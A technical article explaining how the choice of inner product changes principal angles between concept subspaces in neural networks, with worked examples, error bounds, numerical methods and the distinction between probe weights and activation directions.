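# Choosing the inner product when measuring angles between concept subspaces in neural networks

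## What principal angles are and why they need an inner product

Principal angles are a list of angles that describe how two subspaces of a vector space lie relative to each other, as a single angle does for two lines. Statisticians call their cosines canonical correlations. Interpretability researchers use principal angles to judge whether two concepts are related in a neural network. They find the subspace that represents each concept at some layer and compute the angles between the two subspaces. They take small angles as a sign that the concepts share a representation, and angles near 90 degrees as a sign that they do not.

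Computing principal angles requires an inner product, which defines the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. Most studies use the ordinary dot product without saying so. A different inner product can change the angles between the same two subspaces, sometimes by almost 90 degrees.

### Activations and concept subspaces

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network holds an activation h for each token, which is a vector of d numbers, with d in the thousands for large models. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. A concept such as refusal often appears as a consistent displacement of h. The concept subspace is the span (all weighted sums) of one or more directions that a researcher takes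 to represent the concept at a given layer.

Researchers can find such directions in several ways. The simplest is to take the difference between the mean activations over examples with and without the concept. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations, or of differences between activations, varies most. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct h from a few directions in a large dictionary, and a researcher can pick out the directions that respond to the concept. Another option is to train a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the components of h, and keep its weight vector. That vector is a readout, which measures activations rather than displacing them, so a different metric suits it.

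Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, show why principal angles are useful. They studied refusal and sycophancy in six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They matched prompts that bring out a behaviour with prompts that suppress it, subtracted the last-token activations within each pair, and used the top two principal components of these differences as the behaviour's subspace. Their overlap score is the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 for identical ones. When they deleted one category's subspace from the activations, the model's behaviour on other categories changed too, often about as much as on the targeted category. Overlap indicated which pairs could interact but was a poor predictor of how strongly.

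In that study, the raw overlaps between categories of refusal were nearly all high. After the researchers removed the two directions that best tracked the model's choice between refusing and complying, the overlaps ranged from low to high. So how related two categories appeared depended heavily on how much weight a couple of shared directions received.

Other studies summarise the angles differently. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) uses only the smallest angle to compare the subspaces for two quantities in image networks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how a Llama language model does sums with cyclic concepts. It averages the cosines of the angles and compares the result with the averages for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. All three studies use the ordinary dot product.

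### From two lines to two planes

A metric matrix M defines an inner product. M is a symmetric d-by-d matrix that is positive definite, meaning u'Mu > 0 for every nonzero column vector u, where u' is the transpose of u. The inner product of u and v is u'Mv, the length of u is the square root of u'Mu, and u and v are orthogonal when u'Mv = 0. When M is the identity matrix I, the inner product is the dot product.

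A concept with a single direction gives a line through the origin. If a and b are vectors along two such lines, the angle θ between the lines satisfies

cos θ = |a'Mb| / √(a'Ma · b'Mb).

The formula takes the absolute value because a vector and its negative span the same line, so θ lies between 0 and 90 degrees. *Angles between subspaces* (Hitzer, 2013) starts from the Euclidean version of this formula and builds up to higher-dimensional subspaces.

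One angle is not enough to describe how two planes S and T are oriented relative to each other. The cosine of the smallest principal angle, θ₁, is the largest inner product between a vector of length 1 in S and a vector of length 1 in T. The pair that attains this maximum, s₁ and t₁, are principal vectors. The vectors of S orthogonal to s₁ form a line, as do the vectors of T orthogonal to t₁, and the angle between these two lines is θ₂. For larger subspaces, we repeat the maximization among vectors orthogonal to the principal vectors already found in each subspace, until the smaller subspace has no nonzero vectors left. Subspaces of dimensions p and q, with p ≤ q, therefore have p principal angles.

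Björck and Golub's *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces* (1973) gives accurate ways to compute all the principal angles. Recent interpretability work, such as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), takes the successive definition of these angles from that paper. Every step of the definition depends on M, because M determines which vectors have length 1, which are orthogonal, and which pair has the largest inner product.

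A wall and a floor, for example, share the line where they meet, so θ₁ is 0. The directions in each plane at right angles to that line are perpendicular to each other, so θ₂ is 90 degrees. We call such planes perpendicular even though one of their angles is zero. In three dimensions, any two distinct planes through the origin share a line, so both angles can be above zero only in four or more dimensions.

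Bargetz, Klemenc and colleagues (2020) explain in *On angles, projections and iterations* that the principal angles determine the position of two subspaces up to a rotation of both together, so every score that such rotations don't change is a function of the angles. Examples include the average squared cosine, the average cosine and the smallest angle. But a "rotation" here is a map that preserves lengths under the chosen inner product, so switching between these scores does not remove the dependence on M.

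### Whitening is a choice of metric

Many researchers transform the activations and then measure ordinary angles, which is equivalent to choosing an M without writing it down. If D is an invertible matrix, the dot product of the transformed vectors Du and Dv is (Du)'(Dv) = u'D'Dv, which is the inner product of u and v under M = D'D. Conversely, every positive definite M factors as D'D for some invertible D, so any choice of M can be implemented as a transformation.

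Whitening is the best-known example. The activation covariance Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the d coordinates over a stated dataset. Whitening subtracts the mean activation and multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), assuming Σ has an inverse, so that the new activations have variance 1 in every direction. The mean cancels out of any difference between activations, so a direction u becomes Σ^(−1/2)u, and the dot product of two whitened directions is u'Σ⁻¹v. Measuring ordinary angles after whitening is therefore the same as measuring angles in the original space with M = Σ⁻¹. Under this metric, directions along which activations vary a lot become short and those along which they hardly vary become long.

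*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the same identity to a different covariance, that of the unembedding vectors, which a language model multiplies with its final activation to score each possible output token. The dot product after whitening those vectors equals what the paper calls the causal inner product before whitening. M depends on which covariance is used and how it is computed. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) defines whitening with a "covariance" that is the average of hh' with no mean subtracted, which gives a different M when the mean activation is far from zero. Sharma and colleagues' removal of two decision directions is like a limiting case in which D shrinks those directions to zero length and no longer has an inverse.

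Cain argues that the network's own coordinates may have no special status. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W, then replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for an invertible matrix D, leaves the output unchanged, but the angles between activations can change. Cain tried this on a small network trained to classify handwritten digits. Every prediction stayed the same, while the cosine between pairs of hidden activations changed by 0.13 on average. In a small convolutional network trained on photographs, the average change was 0.05.

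The argument is weaker for transformers because it assumes that the next step is linear. In most current designs, each layer first normalises the residual stream, dividing it by a quantity that depends on the vector's Euclidean length or the spread of its entries. An arbitrary D would change that quantity. The Euclidean metric therefore helps set the scale of a transformer layer's inputs, but this doesn't imply that a Euclidean angle measures how related two concepts are.

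### What every metric leaves alone

For every M, two vectors of length 1 have an inner product of 1 only if they are the same vector. A principal angle of zero therefore means that the two subspaces share a direction, whatever the metric. The number of zero angles equals the dimension of the intersection, which *Grassmann angles between real or complex subspaces* (2019) gives for inner products in general. All the angles are zero exactly when the larger subspace contains the smaller one. The dimensions of the two subspaces, and of the space they span together, do not depend on M either.

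Samoilenko and Yakymenko (2008), in *n-Subspaces in linear and unitary spaces*, recall the classical result that, without an inner product, any pair of subspaces S and T breaks up into one-dimensional pieces of four types: a line that lies in both subspaces, in S only, in T only, or in neither. The number of pieces of each type determines the pair up to an invertible linear map, and these numbers are all dimensions. With an inner product, there is a new type of piece, two lines in a plane at an angle strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, which does not break up further into orthogonal pieces.

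Without an inner product, little can be said in practice about how two subspaces relate. Two 2-dimensional subspaces estimated from noisy data in a space of several thousand dimensions will almost never share an exact direction, so their intersection has dimension zero. The only other facts that don't depend on an inner product are the dimensions of the two subspaces, which the researcher usually chose.

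### Any list of nonzero angles is possible

Suppose the subspaces S and T have dimensions p ≤ q and meet only at the origin. Then for any p angles θᵢ, each above 0 and at most 90 degrees, some inner product M makes them the principal angles between S and T.

Let cᵢ be the cosine of θᵢ, so 0 ≤ cᵢ < 1. Let s₁, s₂, … be any basis of S and t₁, t₂, … any basis of T. Because S and T share only the origin, these p + q vectors are linearly independent, and we can add d − p − q more vectors to get a basis of the whole space. Let B be the matrix whose columns are these d basis vectors, which is therefore invertible.

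To choose an inner product it is enough to choose its value on every pair of basis vectors. The table of those values is the Gram matrix, G. Let each basis vector have inner product 1 with itself, let sᵢ and tᵢ have inner product cᵢ, and let every other pair have inner product 0. After a reordering of the basis, G consists of p two-by-two blocks with 1 on the diagonal and cᵢ off it, followed by plain 1s on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of a block are 1 + cᵢ and 1 − cᵢ. Both are positive, so G is positive definite. The metric with this table has to satisfy B'MB = G, which gives

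M = (B⁻¹)' G B⁻¹,

and this M is positive definite because G is.

The principal angles between S and T under M are the θᵢ. The vectors sᵢ have length 1 under M and are orthogonal to one another, and so are the vectors tᵢ. A vector of length 1 in S with coefficients aᵢ and one in T with coefficients bᵢ have an inner product equal to the sum of the terms aᵢbᵢcᵢ. This sum is at most the largest cᵢ, and the corresponding pair sᵢ, tᵢ attains that value. Repeating the search among vectors orthogonal to this pair gives the next largest cosine, and so on.

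The construction can produce angles arbitrarily close to zero and fails only at exactly zero, where cᵢ = 1 and an eigenvalue vanishes. If S and T share a subspace of dimension k, then k of the angles are zero under every metric, and the same construction sets the other p − k freely. Because the bases in the proof were arbitrary, the choice of M also determines which direction in S counts as closest to T. This affects any study that uses the principal vectors, as *Number Sense* does when it takes the closest pair of directions from its two quantity subspaces.

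The size of a nonzero angle therefore depends on the inner product M as well as the two subspaces. For example, the claim that the refusal and sycophancy subspaces are 80 degrees apart is neither true nor false until we specify M.

Comparing many concepts at once restricts the freedom somewhat, because the same M applies to every pair. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be mutually orthogonal under any metric. Samoilenko and Yakymenko's classification also includes four lines in one plane, along e₁, e₂, e₁ + e₂ and e₁ + μe₂. No invertible linear map changes μ, so it limits which sets of angles can occur together. But a few concept directions in a space of thousands of dimensions will usually be linearly independent. The Gram matrix argument then applies to all of them together, so some choice of M can produce any positive definite table of cosines.

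Some metric will always push independent directions towards 90 degrees, so angles near 90 degrees are, on their own, weak evidence for a particular metric. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that language-model representations need extra principles to pick out an inner product, and defines one that makes the basic units of representation ("atoms") orthogonal to each other. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) tries an inner product of this kind on the representations of 128 entities sampled from Wikidata, in several language models. A shared dominant direction raised the Euclidean cosines even between unrelated entities, while under the new metric the angles centred close to 90 degrees. The pairs that stayed most similar were mostly related in meaning, which is better evidence for the metric because orthogonality between atoms does not by itself guarantee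 it.

Standard software makes the choice of inner product easy to overlook. The subspace-angle function in SciPy, a widely used scientific library for Python, takes two matrices and has no argument for M, although its documentation cites a 2002 paper on angles in general scalar products. Knyazev's MATLAB routine *subspacea*, based on the same paper, lets the user supply M and otherwise uses the identity matrix. Written justifications can also overlook the choice. *COSMIC* (2025), a method for finding refusal directions, defends cosine similarity by citing its use in earlier work and describes it as agnostic about whether the space's structure is linear or affine (linear apart from a fixed offset), but its cosine still assumes M = I.

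## Computing the angles under a chosen metric, and how far they can move

Let A be a d-by-p matrix whose columns are a basis of the subspace S, and B a d-by-q matrix whose columns are a basis of T, with p ≤ q. The cosines of the principal angles under M are the singular values of

C = (A'MA)^(−1/2) A'MB (B'MB)^(−1/2).

The largest singular value of C is the maximum of y'Cz over vectors y and z of Euclidean length 1. Repeating the maximization over vectors orthogonal to those already found gives the other singular values.

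The outer factors in C correct for the choice of basis. The entries of A'MA are the inner products under M of A's columns with one another. The columns of A(A'MA)^(−1/2) also span S, but they are orthonormal under M. Every vector in S of length 1 under M is therefore A(A'MA)^(−1/2)y for some y of Euclidean length 1. Unit vectors in T have the same form, with B in place of A and z in place of y, and the inner product under M of a unit vector in S with one in T is y'Cz. The maximum of y'Cz is the largest singular value of C, and it is by definition the cosine of the first principal angle. The later singular values correspond to the later steps of that definition. Björck and Golub prove this for the dot product.

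Choosing a different basis of S multiplies C by an orthogonal matrix, which doesn't change the singular values. *Angles Between Infinite Dimensional Subspaces* (Knyazev, Jujunashvili and Argentati, 2010) defines the angles without bases, using the product of the orthogonal projections onto the two subspaces. This definition works in any Hilbert space (a complete space with an inner product). It also depends on the metric, which determines which projections are orthogonal. Under M, the orthogonal projection onto S is A(A'MA)⁻¹A'M.

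### The calculation in practice

Computing C directly is fine on paper but can lose accuracy on a computer. Björck and Golub point out that when one subspace is a line, the traditional method, which starts from products such as A'A, amounts to solving a least-squares problem through its normal equations. Rounding those products to working precision destroys information that no later step can recover. They orthonormalise the bases directly instead, and their method carries over to any M:

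1. Factor M as L'L. A Cholesky factorisation gives a triangular L. For M = Σ⁻¹, the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2) also works.
2. Multiply the bases by L, and compute the QR factorisations LA = Q₁R₁ and LB = Q₂R₂. The columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal under the dot product, and R₁ and R₂ are small triangular matrices.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of Q₁'Q₂. Its singular values are the cosines.
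4. For each pair of singular vectors y and z, the principal vectors in the original coordinates are AR₁⁻¹y and BR₂⁻¹z.

SciPy's function performs steps 2 and 3 on any two matrices, so a researcher can pass it LA and LB in place of A and B. It lists the largest angle first. Knyazev's *subspacea* accepts M directly, so A and B don't need to be multiplied by L first. In place of M, it also accepts a function that multiplies a matrix by M, which helps when M is too large to store.

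L does not have to be square. If M is the covariance Σ of n activations, L can be the n-by-d table of those activations with the mean subtracted, divided by √(n − 1). Each column of LA lists the n examples' scores on one readout, up to a constant. The cosines are the canonical correlations between the two sets of scores, in the original statistical sense.

### Small angles

The cosine is a poor way to find a small angle θ, because cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2 (with θ in radians) and hardly changes with θ. In double precision, the cosine of any angle below about 10⁻⁸ radians rounds to exactly 1, which is harmless for interpretability. The rounding does matter at lower precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which many language models run, the cosine of every angle below about 3.6 degrees rounds to 1.

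The sine does not have this problem, because sin θ is close to θ for small angles. The sines are the singular values of Q₁ − Q₂(Q₂'Q₁), which is Q₁ minus its projection onto the other subspace. Björck and Golub tested both methods on pairs of subspaces that share exactly one direction, so the smallest angle is zero. In a 26-dimensional case, the computed cosine was 0.99999991, which corresponds to an angle of 0.024 degrees, while the computed sine was zero to eight decimal places.

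Sines, in turn, give inaccurate angles near 90 degrees, where the sine function is flat. In *subspace.m*, a replacement for MATLAB's built-in routine, Knyazev notes that early versions of the built-in routine gave wrong answers for angles below about 10⁻⁸, and later versions gave wrong answers for angles close to 90 degrees. Knyazev and Argentati (2002), in *Principal angles between subspaces in an A-based scalar product*, use sines for small angles and cosines for large ones, and extend this combined method to a general M. SciPy uses the combined method.

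### When M is nearly singular

The condition number κ is the ratio of M's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. One problem with a very large κ is rounding error. *Stability Analysis of QR factorization in an Oblique Inner Product* (2014) analyses the method that uses the Cholesky factor, and its worst-case bound on the error in reconstructing the original matrix from the computed factors grows in proportion to κ. Double precision carries about 16 digits, so a κ of 10¹² could leave only four accurate digits.

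The other kind remains even in exact arithmetic. Suppose Σ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 10⁻⁸, so that the third coordinate hardly varies, and take M = Σ⁻¹. Let two concept directions be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let estimation error add 0.001 to the third coordinate of each. The Euclidean angle stays within a ten-thousandth of a degree of 90 degrees. Under Σ⁻¹, the errors add 0.001²/10⁻⁸ = 100 to the inner product and to each squared length, so the cosine is 100/101 and the angle is 8.1 degrees, which makes the two concepts look almost identical. Regularising Σ, for instance by adding a small constant to its diagonal, limits this effect.

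If M is exactly singular, some nonzero vector w has length zero under M. When w lies in S, A'MA has no inverse, so the formula fails. When w lies in neither subspace, the calculation may still run, but an angle of zero no longer implies a shared direction, because two vectors that differ by w are at distance zero under M.

The basis can be ill-conditioned even when M is not. Björck and Golub show that relative errors of ε₁ and ε₂ in the two basis matrices change each angle by at most about √2(c₁ε₁ + c₂ε₂) radians, where c₁ and c₂ are the ratios of the largest to the smallest singular value of each matrix. Under a general M, the bound applies to LA and LB. For example, the basis vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), scaled to length 1, give a ratio of 4.4 under the dot product. M = diag(100, 1, 1) makes the two vectors nearly parallel and raises the ratio to 42, so the same relative errors in the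 basis can change the angles by roughly ten times as much.

### A worked example

Let d = 5 and Σ = diag(100, 1, 1, 1, 1). The activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first coordinate and 1 along the others. Let

S = span{(3, 1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1, 0)},
T = span{(3, 0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1, 1)}.

We label the basis vectors a₁, a₂ and b₁, b₂, in that order. a₁ and b₁ share a large component along the high-variance coordinate and differ elsewhere, while a₂ and b₂ have no component along that coordinate.

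With M = I, A'A is diag(10, 1), B'B is diag(10, 2) and A'B is diag(9, 1). All three matrices are diagonal, so each cosine takes one division. The cosines are 9/√(10 · 10) = 0.9 and 1/√(1 · 2) = 0.707, and the angles are 25.8 and 45 degrees.

Setting M = Σ⁻¹, the metric for comparing activation directions, divides the first coordinate's contribution by 100. The squared lengths of a₁ and b₁ become 9/100 + 1 = 1.09, and their inner product becomes 0.09. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.09/1.09 = 0.083, so the angle is 85.3 degrees. The other pair stays at 45 degrees, which is now the smaller angle.

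With M = Σ, the metric for comparing readouts, the same contribution grows by a factor of 100. The squared lengths are 901 and the inner product is 900, so a₁ and b₁ are 2.7 degrees apart. In bfloat16, their cosine of 0.9989 would round to 1.

| Metric | Principal angles | Closest pair | Average squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 25.8°, 45° | a₁ and b₁ | 0.66 |
| Σ⁻¹ | 45°, 85.3° | a₂ and b₂ | 0.25 |
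| Σ | 2.7°, 45° | a₁ and b₁ | 0.75 |

The closest pair of directions changes along with the angles. Under the dot product, the closest pair is a₁ and b₁, so a researcher looking for what the two concepts have in common would choose these directions and might then steer the model along them. After whitening, the closest pair is a₂ and b₂, which are orthogonal to a₁ and b₁ under all three metrics. Correcting the reported angle would not fix the follow-up experiment, because the closest directions differ between the two metrics.

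Whitening pushed the concepts apart in the five-dimensional example because a₁ and b₁ shared the high-variance coordinate, but it can also bring concepts together. Let Σ = diag(100, 1, 1) and compare the lines along (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their Euclidean cosine is 1/√10, an angle of 71.6 degrees. Under Σ⁻¹, the squared length of (3, 1, 0) falls from 10 to 1.09, while the length of (0, 1, 0) and the inner product of the two vectors stay at 1. The cosine rises to 1/√1.09 = 0.958, and the angle falls to 16.7 degrees. The angle falls because the high-variance coordinate separates these two lines, and whitening shrinks it.

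### A limit on the change

The condition number of M limits how far an angle can move. If two vectors u and v are at a Euclidean angle θ and at an angle θ_M under M, then

tan(θ/2)/√κ ≤ tan(θ_M/2) ≤ √κ · tan(θ/2).

Wielandt proved the case where θ is a right angle, and Bauer and Householder extended it to any starting angle. The symmetric form above comes from *The Generalized Wielandt Inequality in Inner Product Spaces* (Lin and Sinnamon, 2012), which proves it for any two inner products. The derivation below follows that proof, with one step simplified.

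We only need to consider the plane containing u and v. In that plane we can choose two axes that are orthogonal under both the dot product and M. Let n and N, with n ≤ N, be the lengths under M of the Euclidean unit vectors along these axes. Both n² and N² lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M, so N/n ≤ √κ. Scale u and v to Euclidean length 1, and let r and s be their lengths under M.

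Passing from the dot product to M stretches the plane by n along one axis and by N along the other. The area of the parallelogram with sides u and v therefore grows by a factor of nN:

rs · sin θ_M = nN · sin θ.

Now let u₂ and v₂ be the coordinates of u and v along the axis with the larger stretch, and write D for N² − n². Then r² = n² + Du₂² and s² = n² + Dv₂², while the inner product u'Mv is n² cos θ + Du₂v₂. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives rs ≥ n² + D|u₂v₂|. When we add rs and u'Mv, the terms in D sum to at least zero, which leaves

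rs(1 + cos θ_M) ≥ n²(1 + cos θ).

Since tan(x/2) = sin x/(1 + cos x), dividing the area equation by this inequality gives tan(θ_M/2) ≤ (N/n) tan(θ/2). N/n is at most √κ, so the upper limit is √κ tan(θ/2). Replacing v with −v turns θ into 180° − θ and each tangent into its reciprocal, which gives the lower limit. For lines, we take the smaller of the two angles between u and ±v, and the inequality still holds. In that case, an upper limit above 1 means only that the lines can be perpendicular.

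For a right angle, tan(θ/2) is 1, so tan(θ_M/2) is at least 1/√κ. In terms of cosines, this is Wielandt's inequality:

|cos θ_M| ≤ (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

At κ = 100 the right-hand side is 99/101, and a right angle can shrink to 11.4 degrees. The lines along (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) reach this limit under both M = diag(100, 1, 1) and its inverse. Lin and Sinnamon show that a pair reaches a limit exactly when the sum and difference of its unit vectors lie along the directions that M stretches most and least. The angle shrinks as far as it can when M stretches the sum most, and widens as far as it can when M stretches the difference most.

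| κ | Least angle under M for lines at 90° | Least angle under M for lines at 80° |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.5° | 61.4° |
| 10 | 35.1° | 29.7° |
| 100 | 11.4° | 9.6° |
| 10,000 | 1.1° | 1.0° |

The bound is symmetric, so the middle column also gives the smallest Euclidean angle that M can open to 90 degrees. In every row, M could therefore also have opened the lines at 80 degrees to a right angle. To guarantee that right angles move by less than 5 degrees, κ would have to be below about 1.19. Σ and Σ⁻¹ can differ more from each other than either does from the dot product. Because one stretches the directions that the other shrinks, the factor between them is κ, compared with √κ between either one and the dot product.

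### From lines to subspaces

The same limits hold for every principal angle when the k-th smallest angle under one metric is compared with the k-th smallest under another. The k-th principal angle is the smallest angle φ for which S contains a k-dimensional subspace whose lines all lie within φ of T. Changing the metric doesn't change which subspaces S contains, and the limits apply to each line's angle with T, so they also apply to the k-th angle. Lin and Sinnamon give the result for the smallest angle as a corollary.

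Wielandt's inequality also has a matrix version, which *Remarks on an operator Wielandt inequality* (2015) generalises. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal and the two subspaces are orthogonal under the dot product, it states that

A'MB(B'MB)⁻¹B'MA ≤ ((κ − 1)/(κ + 1))² A'MA,

where "≤" means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. Multiplying both sides by (A'MA)^(−1/2) on the left and right turns the left side into CC', whose eigenvalues are the squared cosines. None of them can exceed the squared limit for lines.

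The number of angles that can move depends on how many eigenvalues of M differ from the rest. If M differs from the identity in a single direction, as diag(100, 1, 1, 1, 1) does, and S and T are orthogonal under the dot product, then A'MB has rank at most 1. Only one principal angle can therefore move from 90 degrees, and it can fall to 11.4 degrees. With 16-dimensional subspaces, such a change would raise the average squared cosine by no more than 1/16, but a researcher who reported only the smallest angle could find a near-perfect match.

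### What the bound implies for a reported angle

The bound is a worst case, and unrelated directions usually stay far from it. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical Euclidean cosine of about 0.016. If M has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest equal to 1, the typical cosine rises only to about 0.028, an angle of more than 88 degrees. Unlike random directions, however, concept directions can share a few dominant directions, as Sharma and colleagues' refusal categories did, and a covariance-based metric may reweight those most.

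A researcher can calculate how far the angles between a particular pair of subspaces S and T can move by replacing κ with the condition number of M restricted to their combined span. This works because the proof used only the stretches that M produces within the plane of u and v. If the columns of Q are an orthonormal basis of the combined span under the dot product, the restricted condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Q'MQ, a matrix with at most p + q rows. In the five-dimensional example it is 94.8 for M = Σ and 16.1 for M = Σ⁻¹. For a Euclidean angle of 25.8 degrees, these values give a lower limit of 2.7 degrees under Σ and an upper limit of 85.3 degrees under Σ⁻¹, which are exactly the angles between a₁ and b₁ under those metrics.

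When the restricted condition number is close to 1, the dot product and M give nearly the same angles. When it is 100, a Euclidean angle of 80 degrees can correspond to any angle from 9.6 to 90 degrees under M. In that case we can't tell from the Euclidean angle whether the concepts are related in the sense that M captures, and more data or a more accurate algorithm won't help. The researcher needs a reason, independent of the angles, for choosing one metric over the other.

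## Telling activation directions from probe weights before comparing them

The right inner product depends partly on the kind of vector being compared. The difference between two class means, δ, is a displacement in activation space. The weight vector of a linear probe, w, is a readout, which gives an activation h the score w'h. Software will compute an angle between any two such vectors because both have d entries. But displacements and readouts change in opposite ways when we change the coordinates of activation space, so they need different metrics.

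### How each one changes with the coordinates

Let A now be an invertible d-by-d matrix, and suppose we rewrite every activation h as Ah. An activation direction v is a difference between activations, so it becomes Av. A readout must still give the same scores, so its new weight vector w̃ must satisfy w̃'Ah = w'h for every h. Therefore A'w̃ = w, so w̃ = A^(−T)w, where A^(−T) is the inverse of the transpose of A.

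Suppose δ and w both equal (1, 1), and we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10. The direction δ becomes (10, 1) and the readout w becomes (0.1, 1). Their dot product is still 2, because adding δ still raises the probe's score by the same amount, but the angle between them has grown from 0 to 78.6 degrees. The difference between the two laws is easy to miss because they coincide when A is a rotation, since A^(−T) then equals A.

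Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that no metric-free conversion exists. In two or more dimensions, the only rule that turns readouts into activation directions in the same way in all coordinates sends every readout to zero. An inner product supplies a rule: under M, the readout w corresponds to the direction M⁻¹w. A cosine between a probe's weights and a steering vector therefore assumes a metric twice, once to convert and once to compare. Yao and colleagues point to a study that compares the two by cosine and also adds both to activations. (A method called dual steering takes account of the difference.)

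### The covariance metric for each

Rewriting h as Ah changes the activation covariance Σ to AΣA'. For two activation directions, the inner product under the inverse covariance becomes

(Aδ₁)'(AΣA')⁻¹(Aδ₂) = δ₁'A'A^(−T)Σ⁻¹A⁻¹Aδ₂ = δ₁'Σ⁻¹δ₂,

which is the same as before. For two readouts, w₁'Σw₂ stays the same because A^(−T) cancels the A' in AΣA'. Swapping the two metrics would spoil both cancellations.

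The quantity w₁'Σw₂ is the covariance of the two probes' scores, so the cosine under Σ is the correlation between those scores. Researchers have found that these cosines predict how well a probe transfers to new data. For activation directions, δ'Σ⁻¹δ is the squared distance between the class means, measured relative to the spread of the activations.

The two metrics agree when w = Σ⁻¹δ for each concept:

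w₁'Σw₂ = δ₁'Σ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹δ₂ = δ₁'Σ⁻¹δ₂.

The same cancellation applies to every pair of columns, one from each basis, so the principal angles between the readout subspaces under Σ equal those between the activation subspaces under Σ⁻¹.

Least-squares probes have this form because their weights are Σ⁻¹ times the covariance between h and the label, which is a multiple of δ for a yes-or-no label. A penalty on the size of the weights breaks the equality because it makes the solution proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, whose direction approaches that of δ as the penalty λ grows. The cosine under Σ is still the correlation between the penalised probes' scores, but it no longer matches the angle between the class-mean differences. The equality also fails if the two probes are trained on datasets with different covariances.

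Suppose a researcher whitens everything with Σ^(−1/2), readouts included. This applies Σ⁻¹ to vectors that already contain a factor of Σ⁻¹, and the inner product becomes

w₁'Σ⁻¹w₂ = δ₁'Σ⁻³δ₂.

Whitening activations with A = Σ^(−1/2) should turn a readout w into A^(−T)w = Σ^(1/2)w, not Aw. Using Aw by mistake matters most when two class means differ slightly along a direction with little variance. For example, let Σ = diag(1, 1, 0.01), and let the differences between class means for two concepts be δ₁ = (1, 0, 0.1) and δ₂ = (0, 1, 0.1), with readouts wᵢ = Σ⁻¹δᵢ.

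| Vectors compared | Metric | Inner product in terms of δ | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation directions | I | δ₁'δ₂ | 89.4° |
| Activation directions | Σ⁻¹ | δ₁'Σ⁻¹δ₂ | 60° |
| Readouts | Σ | δ₁'Σ⁻¹δ₂ | 60° |
| Readouts | I | δ₁'Σ⁻²δ₂ | 8.1° |
| Readouts | Σ⁻¹ | δ₁'Σ⁻³δ₂ | 0.8° |

Even with the plain dot product, the angle between the same two concepts in the same data is 89.4 degrees when measured with the class means and 8.1 degrees when measured with the probes.

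### Why a readout can load on a dimension without signal

Neuroscientists encountered this problem when they tried to interpret classifier weights as brain maps. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the readout a filter and the corresponding displacement an activation pattern. In their simplest example, one sensor records a signal plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and a second sensor records only the distractor, x₂ = d. The best readout is x₁ − x₂, with weights (1, −1). Half of its weight falls on a sensor that carries no signal, because subtracting that sensor's reading cancels the distractor.

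Haufe and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weights by the sensor covariance Σ. For a single readout, the pattern is proportional to Σw, the covariance of each sensor with the readout's score. If s and d are uncorrelated, this gives (1, 0) up to scale, which correctly places the signal in the first sensor only. They prove that for any set of readouts, exactly one set of patterns leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the scores. However, if a probe has picked up the wrong variable, Σw shows where that variable appears rather than the intended one.

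In their second example, two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and share a covariance matrix with variances 1.02 and 0.15 and covariance −0.30. The second coordinate is almost useless alone. Its correlation with the class label is 0.04, compared with 0.83 for the first. Yet the optimal readout, which is proportional to (1, 2), gives the second coordinate twice as much weight as the first and has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. The class-mean difference and the optimal readout for the same concept are 63.4 degrees apart under the dot product.

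To compare a direction with a readout fairly, we can convert the readout to its pattern Σw and measure the angle under Σ⁻¹. The cosine is then

δ'w / √(δ'Σ⁻¹δ · w'Σw),

which no invertible change of coordinates can alter. In the example it equals 1.

The dot product can also make unrelated probes look related. With a third sensor, the heartbeat example becomes x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ + d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are uncorrelated. The best readouts of the two signals are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which are 60 degrees apart under the dot product. They overlap only because both subtract x₃ to cancel the distractor d. Under Σ the angle is 90 degrees, because the readouts' scores are s₁ and s₂, which are uncorrelated.

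Haufe and colleagues say that weights can be read as patterns if the sensors are uncorrelated. The sensors also need equal variances, since Σw is parallel to w only when w is an eigenvector of Σ. Activations in neural networks rarely meet either condition. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) finds the same problem in image networks, where classifier weights predict well whether a concept is present but misrepresent its direction. Patterns estimate the direction better.

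### Which changes of coordinates leave an angle alone

Yao and colleagues audited 19 common quantities, checking how much the coordinates can change without changing each quantity's value. Principal angles and cosines fall in the middle group.

| Changes of coordinates | Examples of what they preserve |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Rank, span, dimension of an intersection, canonical correlations |
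| Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | Principal angles, cosines, effective rank, nearest neighbours |
| Rotations and reflections only | Lengths, distances, the size of an intervention |

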